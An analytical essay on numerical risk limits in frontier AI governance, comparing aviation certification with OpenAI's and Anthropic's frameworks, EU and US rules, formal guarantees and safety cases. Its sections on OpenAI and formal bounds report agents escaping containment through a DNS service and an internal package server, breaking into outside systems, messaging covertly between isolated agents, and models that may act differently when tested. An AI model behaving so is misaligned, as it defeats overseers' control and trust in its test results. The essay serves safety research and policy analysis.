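Aviation regulators require aircraft designers to keep the probability of a catastrophic system failure below a stated number. The main frameworks and laws for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) contain no such limit. Some call for an estimate of how probable a serious harm is, but the estimate can be a word such as "unlikely", and developers don't have to bound its error. Researchers disagree about whether developers should work towards a provable bound or a structured argument with a stated level of confidence.

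### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

Designers of large aeroplanes must show that every catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on rule 25.1309 interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The figure comes from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators decided that the systems of a new design should cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, an assumption the guidance describes as arbitrary, and divided the total equally among them.

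Designers calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. If two channels of a control system fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But if one channel failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both, such as a fire, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure, however improbable, can be catastrophic.

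These calculations do not include a failure rate for software. Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing could confirm a rate near 10⁻⁹. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, developers instead follow stricter procedures when the consequences of an error would be worse. The standard states that following these procedures does not imply any particular failure rate. Aviation's numerical limit applies to the aeroplane's systems, and designers can meet it by adding backups that do not depend on the software. Because an AI model is software, aviation is a weaker precedent for a numerical limit on AI than it first appears.

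### What OpenAI requires of itself

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment to the public. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own. Alignment and filters against dangerous requests matter more once people use the model outside containment.

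According to the news report, OpenAI can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to examine it three minutes later, and it took 2.5 hours to stop the job.

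OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack its containment. As with sampling policies in an MDP, a long run of failed attacks does not rule out an escape route that the attackers missed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a risk estimate. The company published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It is still working out an approach to harmful manipulation, such as election interference. It does not set a maximum acceptable probability for any of these risks.

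OpenAI's decision whether to deploy a model depends largely on capability tiers. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. Before deployment, OpenAI compares the model's test scores with thresholds it set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a tier, while a high score indicates only that it may have. Staff then consider further evidence, such as tests by human experts, and make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment".

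Under the framework, OpenAI errs on the side of caution. It treats the abilities it finds in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better tools or prompts. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This resembles using an upper bound on a risk, but OpenAI does not state how large the margin is, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would cover a model far more capable than the tests suggested or only one slightly more capable.

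OpenAI's rules for its most dangerous models have the same gap. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

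A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter standard for training, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

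### Anthropic's strong arguments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Anthropic repeatedly asks for a "strong argument" from developers in its industry-wide recommendations, for example that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It does not define "strong" by a probability. It also does not promise to follow these recommendations whatever its competitors do, because it fears that a careful company acting alone would only fall behind less careful ones.

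Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, the report must assess in absolute terms the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

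The policy's numerical thresholds measure capability, not risk. One is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automated research. If models' effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' growth in one. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and admits it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

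Before October 2024, the company specified in advance which evaluations it would use and called for a sixfold buffer between its models and a dangerous capability. It dropped both rules because predefined tests can miss new risks or be too strict, its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and it considered the science of evaluation too immature to justify a precise buffer.

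These are fair objections to a fixed list of tests, but choosing the tests later can let a developer rely on whichever result is most favourable. If each of five tests has a 5 per cent chance of making a dangerous model look safe, and their errors are independent, that developer has a 23 per cent chance of approving a dangerous model. Confidence sequences do not prevent this, because they let testers change the number of runs but not replace one test with another. Developers can avoid the problem and still update their tests if they record their choice before seeing the results, or publish the results of every test they ran.

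Outside review is required only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see an almost unredacted report. They assess whether it contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, but they do not have to repeat tests or recalculate estimates. A separate yearly review checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

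*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The same limitation applies to most safety documents in the industry. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, the company itself reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level, to judge whether it has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

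### Laws, codes and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm above a certain size, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion that OpenAI uses. It sets no minimum probability for a risk to be material, so two developers could estimate the same risk at 1 in 1,000 and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is material without either violating a numerical limit.

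The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the estimate as a number, a range or a verbal rating. They also define measurable risk tiers in advance and add a safety margin, whose size they choose, to account for uncertainty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's published summary under the code and its framework under SB 53.

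| Document | Probability of harm | Bound on the error | Rule fixed in advance | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | Estimated, without a limit | Safety margin of unstated size | Test levels, followed by holistic judgement | Outside tests of the most capable models |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Remaining risk assessed, without a numerical limit | None required | Capability thresholds, but no fixed tests | Review of the report in some cases |
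| EU code of practice | Estimated, in numbers or words | Safety margin chosen by the developer | Risk tiers | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | No number required | None required | Thresholds chosen by the developer | Developer describes its use of outsiders |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to a July 2026 analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

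Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. OpenAI has also announced support for two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework without checking its risk estimate. Auditing the estimate would require more, including the raw test results, the method of calculation and a limit to compare the estimate with. If the framework sets no limit, the auditor has no basis for finding that the risk is too high.

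On-site assessment could provide some of what is missing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, independently evaluate the company's safeguards, monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment at the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Assessors with this access may be able to repeat a measurement, which reviewers who only receive a report cannot do.

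### The proposal for a checkable bound

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers to supply a guarantee, which is stronger than an argument. Its approach has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or certificate, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on a probability. For the four-state agent, the world model would be the MDP, the specification would be avoiding *failure* with a given probability, and the certificate would be the list of upper bounds.

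A proof covers every situation in the world model, including those no tester would think to try. This matters if an AI system can recognise tests and behave differently in them. The proof's assumptions are also written down, so critics can challenge each one.

Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, because those systems might manipulate the evidence. A small, independent checker would be a strong defence for the parts of the evidence that developers can express as a proof, because a certificate is just as easy to check when an AI system has produced it.

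The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director, to develop this approach. Its early grants paid for mathematical theory on how to write and combine world models, and for studies of specific uses such as balancing an electricity grid. Bounding the risk of a use like this is a much narrower task than bounding the risk of a chatbot or a general-purpose agent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires such a bound before releasing a language model.

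*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) explains the main objection, which is that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. Dickson considers the most serious threats from AI too complex to model well enough. Better automated mathematics does not remove this difficulty. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Such agents may be able to find very long proofs about a world model, but someone still has to establish that the model leaves out nothing important.

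A short calculation shows how much the accuracy of the world model matters. Let b be the proved bound on the risk if the world model is adequate, d the probability that it is inadequate, and r the risk in that case. Then

total risk ≤ b + d × r

If the proved bound b is 10⁻⁹, the chance d that the proof fails is 1 per cent, and the risk r in that case is unknown, the total risk could be as high as about 0.01. Tightening b to 10⁻¹² would have almost no effect, but other safeguards that keep r below 0.001 would lower the total to about 10⁻⁵. Quoting b alone would give the false confidence that critics fear. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) uses the same reasoning to show that a calculated risk can be far smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong.

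OpenAI's containment failure of July 2026 shows how a world model could be inadequate. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, models in a cybersecurity evaluation evaded controls meant to keep them off the internet. They reached it through Artifactory, an internal service for software packages, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also wrote files to Artifactory to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from one another. A proof that treated Artifactory as a passive store of files would have missed both the internet access and the communication between agents.

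Supporters of formal guarantees can draw a different lesson from the same incident. A network has a limited number of services, and engineers can list which of them accept files or forward requests. A formal model that included these connections might have revealed the routes before any agent used them. Containment is therefore a much more promising target for a proof than everything a language model might do in conversation with the public, although d would still have to account for hardware faults and unknown software flaws.

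### How much confidence a safety case deserves

People who write safety cases accept that much of the evidence about AI will never be a proof. They break a main claim, such as "deploying this model does not pose an unacceptable risk", into smaller claims and attach evidence to each one. The evidence can combine formal proofs, test results and expert judgement. The safety case also needs some measure of how confident to be in the main claim.

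Numerical confidence in a safety argument is hard to justify. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found this challenging, although the attempt helped to improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they suggest having several language models act as a panel of experts, compare their reasons and revise their answers. This makes the process transparent, but language models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

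Graydon and Holloway's 2017 review, *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, shows that proposed formulas can give implausible results. It recommends further validation before anyone uses them to approve a critical system.

If a main claim follows from several smaller ones, the doubt about it is at most the sum of the doubts about them, just as the permitted errors of separate statistical estimates at worst add up. With seven smaller claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, confidence in the main claim could be as low as 65 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent, the average doubt per claim would have to be about 0.14 per cent. Few judgements about AI behaviour are that certain, so an argument that needs many claims to be true can support only modest confidence.

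Independent lines of evidence strengthen a risk estimate, because each can compensate for weaknesses in the others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses several such lines to support one of its main claims, that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all situations is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support this one, and each describes such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training that the new models received, and tests of the new models' alignment.

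The combined strength of the four lines of evidence depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor starts with even odds of misalignment and that each line alone would cut those odds to a quarter. If the lines are independent, the odds fall to 1:256, a probability of about 0.4 per cent. If all four repeat the same information, the odds fall only to 1:4, a probability of 20 per cent.

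A model that recognises when it is being tested could create such an overlap. Its results on alignment tests might be misleading. Earlier models' results might have been misleading too, so the reassuring experience with those models could have the same flaw. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Evidence that does not depend on a model's behaviour in tests would then be worth more than another test of the same type.

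Verbal ratings are also hard to compare with a limit unless their authors define them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10 per cent, while US intelligence agencies use it for 5 to 20 per cent. Either range would be alarmingly high for a global catastrophe, but could be acceptable as the chance that a smaller claim within a safety case is false, if other safeguards would still prevent harm. Anthropic's report separately assesses whether its safeguards would prevent harm from misalignment, and rates this only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour.

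### Common ground and evidence that could change minds

Supporters of guarantees, their critics and people who write safety cases prefer different methods, but they all consider ordinary testing insufficient for rare catastrophes. They also want developers to state their assumptions so that others can look for mistakes. A formal bound could serve as one piece of evidence within a safety case, and the surrounding argument could explain why the world model is adequate. The three groups disagree mainly about how small the doubt about a world model can become for a system that acts in open-ended surroundings.

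Supporters of guarantees should become less optimistic if real failures keep happening in ways that careful modellers had left out. Researchers could measure this by having one team write a world model of a company's containment and another team compare it with incidents that the first team had not heard about. If most of the incidents were impossible in the model, a small proved bound would be little evidence that the real risk is small.

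Critics should take the approach more seriously if such a bound held up in practice. Developers could, for example, publish a proved limit of one escape per 1,000 runs for a containment system and then count the escapes. If the limit were true and the runs independent, the chance of four or more escapes in 1,000 runs would be at most about 2 per cent, so a bad bound would soon become apparent. A long record within the limit would support the world model under the conditions tested, but not for much more capable agents.

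The most useful evidence for safety cases would be a record of how often their claims turn out to be true. Suppose a developer assigns a probability of at most 5 per cent to each of 40 independent events, such as a monitor missing a particular staged attack. On average, no more than about two should happen. If six or more did, the developer was probably overconfident, because accurate 5 per cent estimates would produce that result only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Developers can test many of the smaller claims that support a claim about global catastrophe in this way, though not the catastrophe claim itself.

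Such a record has to include failures. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigates every breakdown of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it publicly when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. An outside assessor would also need access to the unpublished incidents, since omitting them could make the developer's estimates look more reliable than they are.
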